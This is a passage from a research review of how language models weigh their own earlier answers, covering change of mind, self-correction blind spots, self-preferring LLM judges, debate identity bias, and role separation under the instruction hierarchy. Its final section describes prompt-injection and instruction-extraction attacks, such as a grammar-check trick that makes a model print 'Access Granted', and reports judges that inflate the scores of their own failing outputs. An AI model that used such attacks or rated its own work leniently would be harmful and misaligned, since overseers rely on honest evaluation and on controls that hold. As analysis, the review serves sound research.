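| Commitment | No advantage | Advantage |
| Recognition | Advantage | No advantage |
| Copying | Advantage | Advantage |

### A first answer shown or hidden

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model repeats an answer it can't see. In their main experiment, they gave 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities to Gemma 3 12B, which answered about three-quarters correctly. A second prompt then repeated the question and added advice from a fictional language model. The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and its choice, which was the same as Gemma's first answer, the opposite, or hidden behind "xx". Half of the prompts showed Gemma's first answer in the assistant's turn, and the other half replaced it with "xx". Unlike a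 person, a language model has no memory of an earlier answer that the prompt leaves out.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Most of the gap comes from prompts with opposing advice, where the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the adviser's choice was "xx", Gemma never changed a visible answer. Judging from the averages, it changed about 12% of hidden answers, and these changes reflect only random sampling and the altered prompt.

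Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview also changed their earlier answers less often when those answers were visible than when they were hidden. The difference was small in GPT-4o, which changed 83.8% of visible answers and 87.9% of hidden ones after opposing advice.

Seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two options, and compared it with the value Bayes' rule gives for the model's first estimate and the adviser's accuracy. When Gemma 3 12B saw its own answer and no advice, its confidence was on average 0.21 above that value. The first answer came from the same knowledge the model uses the second time, so it is not new evidence and should not have raised confidence.

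Gemma also erred in the opposite direction, giving too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. On a question with two options, an adviser who is right with probability r should reverse an answer only if the model's confidence in that answer is below r. With its first answer hidden and an adviser who was 60% accurate, Gemma switched more than half the time when its confidence was below 0.92. With an adviser who was 50% accurate, whose advice is worthless, it did so when its confidence was below 0.77.

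These two errors can cancel each other out. When Gemma 3 27B received opposing advice, its confidence in its first answer was 0.34 too low if the answer was hidden, but on average within 0.01 of the Bayesian value if the answer was visible. Someone who tested only visible answers would have concluded that the model weighed this advice correctly.

### Copying, and answers credited to another model

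Showing the model its earlier answer not only identifies that answer as its own but also puts an option's letter in the prompt. To test whether the model was just copying that letter, Kumaran and colleagues gave it a very easy task, picking the even number from a pair of two-digit numbers. In some prompts, they replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the visible answer in 74.5% of these cases, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own correct one.

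This rules out blind copying, but the model may still copy when its confidence is low, as it often was about latitudes, because it then has less basis for overriding the answer shown. Even on this trivial task, the model kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, though the advice may have supported some of them.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the effect arises because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. They listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both there. The model changed 17.2% of its first answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden, so the greater weight of prompt text can't be the main cause. It may still contribute, because a figure caption describes the effect as significantly smaller than before, although the article's main text describes it as no smaller.

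In the most informative control, the prompt showed an answer but attributed it to another language model of similar size. The model changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, so the effect of showing the answer disappeared. If the effect came from copying or from the mere mention of a letter, it should have remained, because the letter was still in the prompt. Informativeness can't explain the result either, because the model was influenced only by its own earlier answer, which is not new evidence, while another model's answer is new evidence if that model does better than chance.

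However, the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while the main experiment included no such remark about the model's own answer. Declared reliability therefore changed along with the source's identity, and a remark like this might lead a model to ignore any source. A fairer comparison would also tell the model that its own accuracy is unknown.

### The same error in the user's turn and the assistant's turn

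In the latitude questions, the model really had written the answer that it kept. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether position is enough on its own by using errors that the tested models had not made. The same error appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the assistant's reply. In the simplest kind of item, the question asks for 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3." Harder items contain faulty solutions to mathematics problems. The outcome is whether the model still arrives at the right answer, and Tsui summarises it as a "blind spot":

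blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn) ÷ (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

If a model recovers from 60% of errors in the user's turn but only 21% of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%. This can't be explained by the models recognizing their own writing, since they had written none of the errors.

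Commitment could explain this result, but so could the place where the model starts writing. After an error in the user's message, the model begins a new reply and has to respond to what it has just read. After an error in the assistant's turn, it continues a reply that already looks complete, so the most natural next step is to end it, as the model did in the 1 + 1 example. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from position in the turn, and therefore makes claims about conversational role but not about authorship.

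Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word doesn't change whose error it appears to be, but it makes stopping there unnatural and usually introduces a correction. This suggests that much of the blind spot comes from a tendency to stop after an answer, because pressure to stay consistent with the answer should be harder to remove.

Tsui attributes the habit to the training examples. In five common training datasets for ordinary chat models, the median example contained no correction markers such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some recovered slightly more often from errors in their own turn.

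Moving an error to the user's turn helped much less when the model had made the error itself. Models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors they had left uncorrected in their original replies. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the others. The catches can't all be attributed to the change of role, because models might have caught some of these errors on a second look in a new turn even if the errors were still presented as their own.

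### Crossing apparent and actual authorship

Khullar and colleagues avoided the problem of the finished reply by asking for a judgement in a new turn. They also varied who had written the text, so their measurement is the most complete of these. In the part on code correctness, models wrote patches (proposed changes to a program) for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests. A model then rated how correct a patch was on a ten-point scale, and the tests showed whether it worked.

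The rating prompt had three formats. In the baseline format, the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as an earlier assistant reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. The patch could also, separately from the format, be the rating model's own (on-policy) or come from elsewhere (off-policy).

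Explicitly labeling who wrote a patch made little difference to how risky models rated it. Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in the user's message and attributed the same patch to the rating model, to another model or to nobody. Each model's average risk ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Placing a patch in the assistant's turn changed ratings considerably more, mostly when the rating model had written the patch.

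The study used AUROC to measure how much worse the ratings became. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so a perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Format | GPT-5 rating its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.99 | Not given |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
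| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In the baseline format, GPT-5 would rate the failing patch above the working one in about 1 in 100 pairs. This rose to 8 in 100 when the patch appeared as its earlier reply and 11 in 100 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. These two formats raised its ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, because a working patch's rating can't rise much if it is already high.

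It is not entirely clear which model did the rating. The table follows a figure caption, but the main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater for all the figures. If the caption is right, the two columns differ in rater as well as authorship, and GPT-5 may just be more sensitive to format than Claude. A larger comparison, in which several models rated one another's patches, makes this less of a concern because the shift between formats was generally largest when a model rated its own patches.

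A larger budget for hidden reasoning did not consistently reduce the effect in Claude Sonnet 4, whereas reasoning models barely showed the blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench*. The two effects of the assistant's turn therefore probably have different causes, and the tendency to stop probably matters only when the model has to continue a reply.

### Whether wording or familiarity could explain the pattern

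The gap between formats often disappeared when another model had written the patch. Khullar and colleagues argue that this rules out generic prompt wording as the explanation, because a baseline prompt that merely sounded harsher should produce the same gap whoever wrote the patch.

This argument accounts for wording that adds a fixed amount to every rating, but wording can also change how a model reads. Suppose the model reads less carefully when asked a casual follow-up question, and gives more credit to familiar-looking code when it reads less carefully. The follow-up format would then raise its ratings of its own patches but not of other models' patches, even if it did not know who wrote them. A familiarity bonus of the same size in both formats would cancel out, because both contain the same patch, but a bonus that is larger in the follow-up format would still affect the comparison.

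In the previous-turn format, the experimenters insert the patch into the conversation, and the model has no separate memory of having written it, so only the text can indicate who actually did. If the model treats its own patches differently, the cause must be something in them, such as their style, predictability or kinds of mistakes. These features might let the model recognise its own work, or they might raise the rating directly. Crossing format with authorship shows that the features matter, but not which of these explanations is correct. The same ambiguity affects studies of judge models that prefer their own outputs. A more decisive test would use patches by another model that are as predictable to the rater as its own.

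The mistakes in a patch may matter as much as its style. A model's own failing patches contain errors that it didn't detect while writing them, whereas another model's errors may be obvious to it. The model will rate an obviously broken patch near the bottom of the scale in every format, so changing the format can have little effect on the rating.

Labels may also have differed between the conditions. According to an appendix, the raters in the cross-model tests were told that a different model had produced the text. If so, a model's own patches and other models' patches differed in their stated author as well as their actual one. Labels had little effect when the patch was in the user's message, but Khullar and colleagues did not test them separately on text in the assistant's turn. They might matter most there, since the effect of a visible answer vanished when Kumaran and colleagues credited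 it to another model. An experimenter could separate the effects of stated and actual authorship by putting another model's patch in the assistant's turn without saying who wrote it.

A model's ratings can shift when something is presented as its own, even if the model did not produce it. In computer-use tasks with prepared actions, risk ratings fell when the action appeared as the model's own. In another test, ten models rated the harmfulness of fixed essays that they had not written. When an essay appeared as their own, three models were more lenient, by up to 0.74 points on the ten-point scale, and seven were harsher, by up to 2.42 points. If models generally protected whatever appeared as their own, we would not expect most of them to become harsher.

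### Chosen options and other options

Multiple-choice questions allow a closer comparison between a model's attachment to its own choice and the influence of any answer shown in the prompt. Khullar and colleagues had models rate every option from 0 to 10, choose one and then rate them all again. As a control, the prompt could present a different option as the chosen one. If ratings rise equally for whichever option the prompt presents as chosen, the cause is anchoring on visible text. A larger rise for the option the model actually chose points to a preference for its own choice.

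The models raised their ratings of the options they had chosen. But the study gives no figures for the other prefilled options, so we can't tell how much of the rise was specific to the models' own choices.

Even a specific rise could occur without any commitment, because a choice reveals preferences that a rating can miss. Suppose a model slightly prefers option A to option B but rates both at 7. It chooses A, then rates A at 8 and B at 7 on the second pass. A's rating has risen, although choosing it changed nothing. To check for this, the experimenter could have the model rate the options twice before choosing. If the option it later chooses already rises between those two ratings, that part of the increase can't be an effect of the choice.

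### Debates with and without labels

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. The debate would be pointless if the copies favored their own answers or automatically deferred to others. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured both tendencies in debates between five copies of a model. Each copy saw its own first answer, introduced as its most recent opinion, followed by one other copy's answer, introduced as another agent's opinion.

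They considered only cases in which the two answers differed. Conformity is the share of these cases in which a copy adopts the other answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it keeps its own. The gap between them is conformity minus obstinacy. Choi and colleagues then removed the labels and measured the gap again. The Identity Bias Coefficient is the difference:

Identity Bias Coefficient = gap with labels − gap without labels

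A positive coefficient means that the labelled prompt favours the other copy's answer, and a negative one that it favours the copy's own.

They justify the subtraction with a simple model of belief. A copy starts with some amount of belief in each answer, and each answer it reads adds a weight to that amount, which can differ between its own answer and the other copy's. The probability of an answer is its share of the total. Suppose a copy starts with 5 units for its own answer and 3 for the other, and the labelled answers add 1 and 4. The totals are 6 and 7 out of 13, so the gap (other minus own) is 1/13. If the unlabelled answers add 2.5 each, the totals are 7.5 and 5.5, and the gap is −2/13. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives a coefficient of 3/13, or 0.23. This equals the difference in weights (4 − 1) divided by the total, because the difference in starting beliefs cancels.

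| Model and task | Gap with labels | Gap without labels | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, medicine | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.584 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sentence completion | 0.507 | −0.032 | 0.539 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.307 |
| Mistral 7B, school mathematics | −0.302 | −0.157 | −0.145 |

The coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. With labels, Qwen 2.5 32B adopted the other copy's answer in 80.0% of disagreements about medicine and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%.

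Some of the smaller coefficients may be noise. All the answers come from the same model, so without labels a copy has no information about which answer was its own, and the unlabelled gap should be zero on average. The measured unlabelled gaps ranged from −0.157 to 0.111. Eleven of the 20 coefficients are larger in magnitude than any of these gaps, and all eleven are positive. Mistral may be a real exception in mathematics, since its labelled gap of −0.302 is well outside that range.

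The coefficient measures more than the effect of the labels. In the labelled prompt, the copy's own answer always came first and the other answer last, directly before the instructions, while the unlabelled prompt put them in random order. Earlier experiments with an expert's claim suggest that the last position can matter by itself. The labelled prompt also introduced the second answer with "Based on the following other agents' opinions" and then asked for an updated response that took those opinions into account. This could reasonably be read as a request to move towards the other agent. In the unlabelled prompt, the same request covered both answers equally.

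Removing the labels made models less likely to abandon correct answers during debates. On medical questions, Qwen 2.5 32B switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 64.3% less often, and from a wrong answer to a correct one only 14.9% less often. Overall accuracy, however, hardly changed in the three models for which Choi and colleagues compared it. They argue that this is to be expected because hiding the labels gives the copies no new evidence about which answer is right.

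Differences in how the prompts presented the earlier answer may explain why models deferred to another copy in the debate but were reluctant to change a visible answer in the latitude experiment. The debate prompt put the copy's earlier answer in the user's message and explicitly labeled it as the copy's own, a kind of label that barely changed ratings of code. In the latitude experiment, the earlier answer was in the assistant's turn. Even there, Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight, so the same model can both stick to its answer and defer to others, and the prompt may determine which tendency is stronger.

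Two changes to the debate would test this. The first would swap the labels, so that the copy's own answer appears as the other agent's, while keeping the order and instructions fixed. If the preference moves with the labels, the labels are the cause. If it stays with the last answer, the cause is position or wording. The second would move the copy's first answer to the assistant's turn and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the copy then keeps its answer more often, the answer's placement has an effect beyond that of the label.

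## Quality, length and familiarity as stand-ins for authorship

Developers often use one language model to grade the outputs of others. Such judges tend to favour their own outputs even when the prompt doesn't say who wrote what. This may be because a judge recognises its own text, but the preference could also come from quality, length or familiar phrasing, or from the question being too hard for the judge to tell which answer is wrong.

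Two studies from 2024 proposed the explanations for self-preference that later work has tested. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models favoured their own news summaries more strongly when they were better at recognising them. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri instead proposed familiarity, measured by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model gives each successive word or word fragment of a text, so it is low when the text is predictable to the model. A model's own outputs usually have low perplexity for it, because it writes by choosing likely words. If recognition drives the preference, the judge is responding to authorship, but if familiarity drives it, the judge should favour equally predictable text by anyone.

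### Justified and harmful self-preference

Researchers have to rule out quality before testing either explanation, and this is easiest to do on tasks with right answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks came from MATH500 (mathematics problems), MMLU and MBPP+ (short programming problems with tests). Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

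Models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. This could reflect good judgement or bias. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues took the pairs in which exactly one answer was right and calculated two rates:

legitimate self-preference ratio = (own answer chosen and right) ÷ (own answer chosen)

harmful self-preference propensity = (own answer chosen and wrong) ÷ (own answer wrong)

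On MATH500, the legitimate ratio was 96.6% for the largest Qwen model and 95.2% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly favour themselves for good reason. But this ratio depends heavily on how often the judge's own answer was right. A judge that wrote the right answer in 95 of 100 such pairs would have a legitimate ratio of 95% even if it always chose its own answer without reading either.

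Such a judge is identifiable by its harmful rate, which would be 100%. Qwen 2.5 72B's rate was 86% on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models tended to have higher rates, though they had fewer wrong answers to favour.

Even a rate of 86% doesn't show that a judge is responding to authorship. The judge may overlook a mistake it also missed when writing the answer, as with the failing patches that models rated, and it might prefer the same answer whoever wrote it.

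### Votes for other models' wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control that they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They start with a question on which the judge's answer was wrong, or worse than a reference model's answer. They measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference. Then they replace the judge's answer with one by another model that also lost to the reference, and measure again. The question is just as hard for the judge, but now it has no answer of its own to favour. The difference is the surplus that its own answer receives:

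surplus = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

If several other models failed the question, the second term is the average over their answers. Here is an invented example with three questions that a judge got wrong:

| Question | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for others' wrong answers | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% (average of 50% and 70%) | +10 |
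| 2 | 40% | 45% | −5 |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | +10 |
| Average | 55% | 50% | +5 |

The judge votes for its own wrong answers 55% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 50% of the time, so only 5 percentage points are specific to its own answers. Without the control, a researcher would report harmful self-preference of 55%. A paired t-test then checks whether a 5-point difference could easily arise by chance.

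Roytburg and colleagues reran experiments from four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the combinations of judge and task still showed statistically significant self-preference beyond the baseline. The table gives some of the extremes, in percentages and percentage points. The column for other models is calculated from the two published figures beside it.

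| Judge and task | Own inferior answer | Others' inferior answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

The 89.6% figure is easy to misread because it is a share of the judge's whole rate of voting for its own inferior answers, and much of that rate is ordinary error. Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong answers on MMLU less than a fifth of the time, which few people would call self-preference.

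The 10.4% is also a net figure. Averaging the percentage reductions over the 50 combinations outside news summarisation reproduces the 89.6%. In 16 of those combinations, the reduction exceeds 100% because the judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own, and these cases offset the judges that did favour themselves. In the 28 combinations with a significant surplus, the baseline removed about 75% of it on average. The remaining quarter is probably somewhat too high, because selecting significant results favours large ones. Still, the remaining bias is concentrated in particular judges, where it is considerable.

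On MMLU it grew steadily with the size of the Qwen judges, from 2.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 in the largest.

### The same wrong answer

The baseline compares inferior answers with other inferior answers, but a question can have several wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer is (A), a judge's own answer is (B), and another model's is (C). The judge will probably vote for (B) more readily than (C) because it believes (B) is correct, and the main test would count this as extra votes for its own work.

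Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran a check using only substitute answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's. Averaged over the mathematics, knowledge and programming tasks, three of the 11 judges still favoured their own version: Llama 3.3 70B by 13.5 points, Qwen 2.5 32B by 11.8 and Qwen 2.5 72B by 7.9. The other eight had averages at or below zero. Because both answers reached the same result, belief in that result can't explain the three preferences. The remaining explanations are other differences between the answers, such as their reasoning, wording and authorship. This check is the study's strongest evidence that some judges favour their own text as such, but it doesn't separate recognising the author from liking the way the answer is argued.

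The effect of one proposed remedy, having judges reason before voting, is also less clear when measured against the baseline. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced harmful self-preference, and reduced it further in models trained to reason at length. But when Roytburg and colleagues had ordinary chat models reason step by step, the surplus over the baseline fell in some cases and rose in others. With reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B's surplus on MMLU fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, while Qwen 2.5 14B's on MATH500 rose from −2.8 to 18.4. The comparison is rough because the runs with and without reasoning used different numbers of wrong answers. Reasoning may make a judge better at spotting wrong answers in general without making it treat its own wrong answers the same way as other models'.

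The summarisation results need more caution. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 both voted for other models' inferior summaries far more often than for their own, the opposite of what Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported for these models. But the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer models. The matching guarantees only that GPT-5 judged both the substitute and GPT-4's summary worse than the same reference summary. The substitute could still be the better of the two, and then GPT-4 would be right to prefer it. The rerun also measured only votes, so it did not test whether the models that recognise their own text best favour it most.

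### Answers of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models to 100 questions. Answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. The 20 models then judged these pairs in both orders. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline, which is the share in which it chose a designated target answer both times when other models wrote both answers.

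LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured those of others, and three showed no significant bias either way.

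Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't remove general preferences for length or style, although they argue that it does. Every pair by other models enters twice, once with each answer as the target. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs in which the judge makes the same choice in both orders, whatever the reason for the choice. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would choose its own answer 100% of the time against a baseline of 50%. Its bias score would be 50 points, although authorship played no part. LongCat-Flash-Chat may write the kind of answer it favors as a judge, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not.

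### Length, perplexity and recognition

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested these features directly. Twelve models judged one another's outputs on three benchmarks, looking at one output at a time and deciding whether it met a specific criterion. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests. HealthBench contains medical conversations with criteria written by people, and the study treated the majority vote of five models as the correct verdict on those criteria.

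One study measured how often a judge marked a criterion as passed when the output had failed it, then divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of the tests that its own programs failed but only 1.9% of those that programs by models from other families failed, a ratio of about 20. The next highest ratio was about 6, and several judges had ratios close to 1.

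GPT-5's failures may be subtler than those of weaker models and therefore harder to catch. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, so this difficulty seems to explain part of the effect. It may explain more than these figures suggest, because one program can fail a test by missing a special case while another fails it because it hardly works at all. GPT-5 may also misread the problem in the same way when it writes the program and when it judges it.

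For length, the judge's own outputs were divided into quarters from shortest to longest. The table shows the ratios for all three features.

| Group of outputs | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
| Lowest-perplexity quarter | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Judge recognised as its own | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
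| Judge did not recognise | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

On LiveCodeBench and HealthBench, judges were more lenient with their own outputs when these were long, perhaps because long outputs are harder to check. This doesn't show how much self-preference would remain at equal length. The stated aim was to compare outputs of matched length, but the description of the length split mentions sorting only the judge's own outputs. If only those were sorted, a judge's longest programs were still compared with other models' programs of every length.

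The perplexity comparison is clearer because it sorted all outputs by how predictable they were to the judge. It covers only the nine judges with open weights, since calculating perplexity requires a model's probabilities. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be about 1 among equally familiar outputs. In the most predictable quarter, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench (1.01 to 1.06) and 0.94 on IFEval, where the interval included 1.

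Self-preference thus remained on two of the three benchmarks, but on HealthBench it was tiny. A quarter of all outputs is a broad group, and the judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable within it, so finer matching might lower the 1.48 further. The other three quarters provide little evidence, because a judge's own outputs rarely fall into them and the estimates there are extremely uncertain.

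Whether the judges recognised an output made a larger difference. The same nine judges also predicted whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, they were lenient with their own programs when they recognised them and slightly stricter than usual when they did not. The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, where they showed hardly any self-preference even for outputs they recognised. On IFEval, the ratios for recognised and unrecognised outputs were too close to tell apart.

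These results fit the link that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported, but they don't show that recognition causes the leniency. A model may claim a program as its own because it looks correct, and judge that it passes its tests for the same reason. The claim and the verdict would then be correlated without either causing the other. A useful comparison would be other models' outputs that the judge wrongly claims. If attributing a text to itself makes the judge lenient, it should be lenient with those too, even when apparent correctness is held constant.

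### Matching away the effect of authorship

Controlling for perplexity or style can remove the effect under study along with the rival explanation, a risk that mostly doesn't arise when controlling for quality. In an unlabelled comparison, authorship can influence the judge only through features of the text. If a judge recognises its own writing by its predictability, then predictability is a mediator, the variable through which authorship affects the judgement. Comparing only equally predictable texts would remove that effect.

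Suppose a judge wrongly passes 60% of the bad answers it finds predictable and 30% of those it doesn't, whoever wrote them. It finds 90% of its own bad answers predictable, but only 20% of other models'. It will pass 57% of its own bad answers (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30) and 36% of the others (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30), a gap of 21 points. A comparison matched on predictability would show no self-preference, because the judge passes its own and other models' bad answers at the same rate when they are equally predictable.

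The conclusion that authorship doesn't matter is right if the judge simply favors predictable text, but wrong if the judge attributes predictable text to itself and is lenient with whatever it attributes to itself. Both cases would produce the same numbers in the example, and further matching can't separate them. An experimenter has to change which author the judge attributes the text to while keeping the text fixed, as in the experiments that presented identical text under changed authorship.

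A preference that remains after good matching is therefore more informative than one that disappears. The ratio of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench is evidence that perplexity isn't the whole cause, although the quarter is broad and perplexity may still vary within it. A ratio of 1 would not have ruled out that judges recognise their own work through perplexity. The check with identical wrong answers has the same limitation, because the eight judges with no surplus there could still recognise their own work partly by its mistakes when answers differ.

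Which properties of the answers to match depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who runs a leaderboard wants to know whether a judge gives its own answers more credit than they deserve. They only need to match quality and the difficulty of spotting errors, because undeserved credit harms competing models whether it comes from recognition or from a preference for familiar phrasing. Matching perplexity as well would hide some of the unfairness. A researcher who wants to know whether the judge responds to authorship needs to run the comparison with and without perplexity matched, and then run a test that changes the apparent author.

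## Role tags, position and writing style

Each message in a chat has a role tag that names its source, unlike the unlabelled texts that judges compare. When a model obeys the system message over the user's, it may be relying on this tag. It could also be relying on the fact that the system message comes first, sets the task or sounds like a policy.

### How a chat becomes one text

A language model receives a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A small program called a chat template assembles the sequence. In Llama 3's format, each message starts with a header, which is the name of the role between two special tokens, and ends with another special token. The sequence ends with an assistant header, and the model writes its reply from there.

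Chat templates differ in ways that limit experiments. Gemma 3 has no system role, so its template puts the system text into the user's turn. Qwen 3.5's template rejects a system message that isn't first, so experiments can't test the system tag later in the conversation.

Developers usually train models to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that training fixes these role labels in advance. The tag is a weak signal because a sentence has the same tokens whichever header precedes it, so the model has to connect the sentence to a header that may be hundreds of words back. Position, task type and style are often easier to pick up, and in ordinary training data they nearly always agree with the tag. A model that learned to obey whatever comes first would give the same answers on such data as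 one that read the tag, so training would not correct it.

### The same sentence in two messages

The most direct control places the same text under each tag. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) bases a score on this control. The system message sets a task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and the user message supplies the text. One of the two messages also contains a probe, such as "Tell me what a group of crows is called." If the word "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the probe instead of analysing it.

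separation score = (probes answered in the system message but not in the user message) ÷ (probes answered in the system message)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the system message, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the user message instead. Its score is the share of those 80 that it no longer answers, which is 20/80, or 25%. On 9,160 such items, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 20.8% and Llama 3 8B scored 30.8%.

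A model may score low even if it notices the tag. Chat models learn to answer users' questions, so answering one about crows in a user message may be the right response. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) makes the related point that the same tool message can be an instruction in one context and data in another. High scores can also be misleading. The smallest Gemma model scored 73.2% but answered only 36.7% of the probes in the system message, and Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to do two tasks at once.

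When the prompt told GPT-4 to follow only the instructions in the task block, its score rose to 95.3%. That prompt also wrapped the task and the data in visible markers, so GPT-4 may have relied on those markers instead of the role tags.

### Shortcuts through task type and position

Moving a probe from the system message to the user message also moves it further from the start of the text. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell the roles apart and then examined which cues the models had learned to use.

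They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples in which the user message could be read as either input for the system's task or a separate request. For example, when the task was to classify questions as factual, opinion or hypothetical, the right reply to "What if humans could live forever?" was "Hypothetical". They then tested the model on attacks written by users in online games, where players try to extract a model's instructions or trick it into granting access. The training data contained no such attacks, so the model could not succeed by remembering their wording.

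The model resisted the attacks much better, but some easy ones still worked. In one, the user asked for a grammar check of the sentence "Access Granted", and the model complied by printing it. Grammar checks were similar to the tasks given in system messages during training, so Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. If the model had been using the roles, its replies should have changed, but they stayed largely the same. The model was identifying the instruction by the type of task it described, whichever message it was in.

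Adding swapped examples to the training data removed most of this shortcut, but another remained. When Wang and colleagues put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction, the model often obeyed the user instead. Putting the same sentences after the instruction had much less effect, so the added length can't be the main cause. In one simplified attack, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first insertions.

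The meaning of the general sentences might have distracted the model, so Wang and colleagues inserted blank text instead. In a further test, they left the text unchanged but raised the position numbers that the model gives to the tokens of the main instruction, as if the instruction stood further from the start. In both tests, the model followed the instruction less as this distance grew. They conclude that the model gave special authority to the first tokens and treated all later tokens alike. The unfamiliar numbering might also have made the prompt harder for the model to process, but this can't explain the result with blank text.

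For their proposed remedy, they fine-tuned models with a gap of 256 or 512 between the last position number in the system message and the first in the user message. The order within each message stayed the same. The table shows the share of attacks that Llama 3 8B resisted.

| Attacks | Before training | Original examples | Original examples with a gap | Swapped examples added, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
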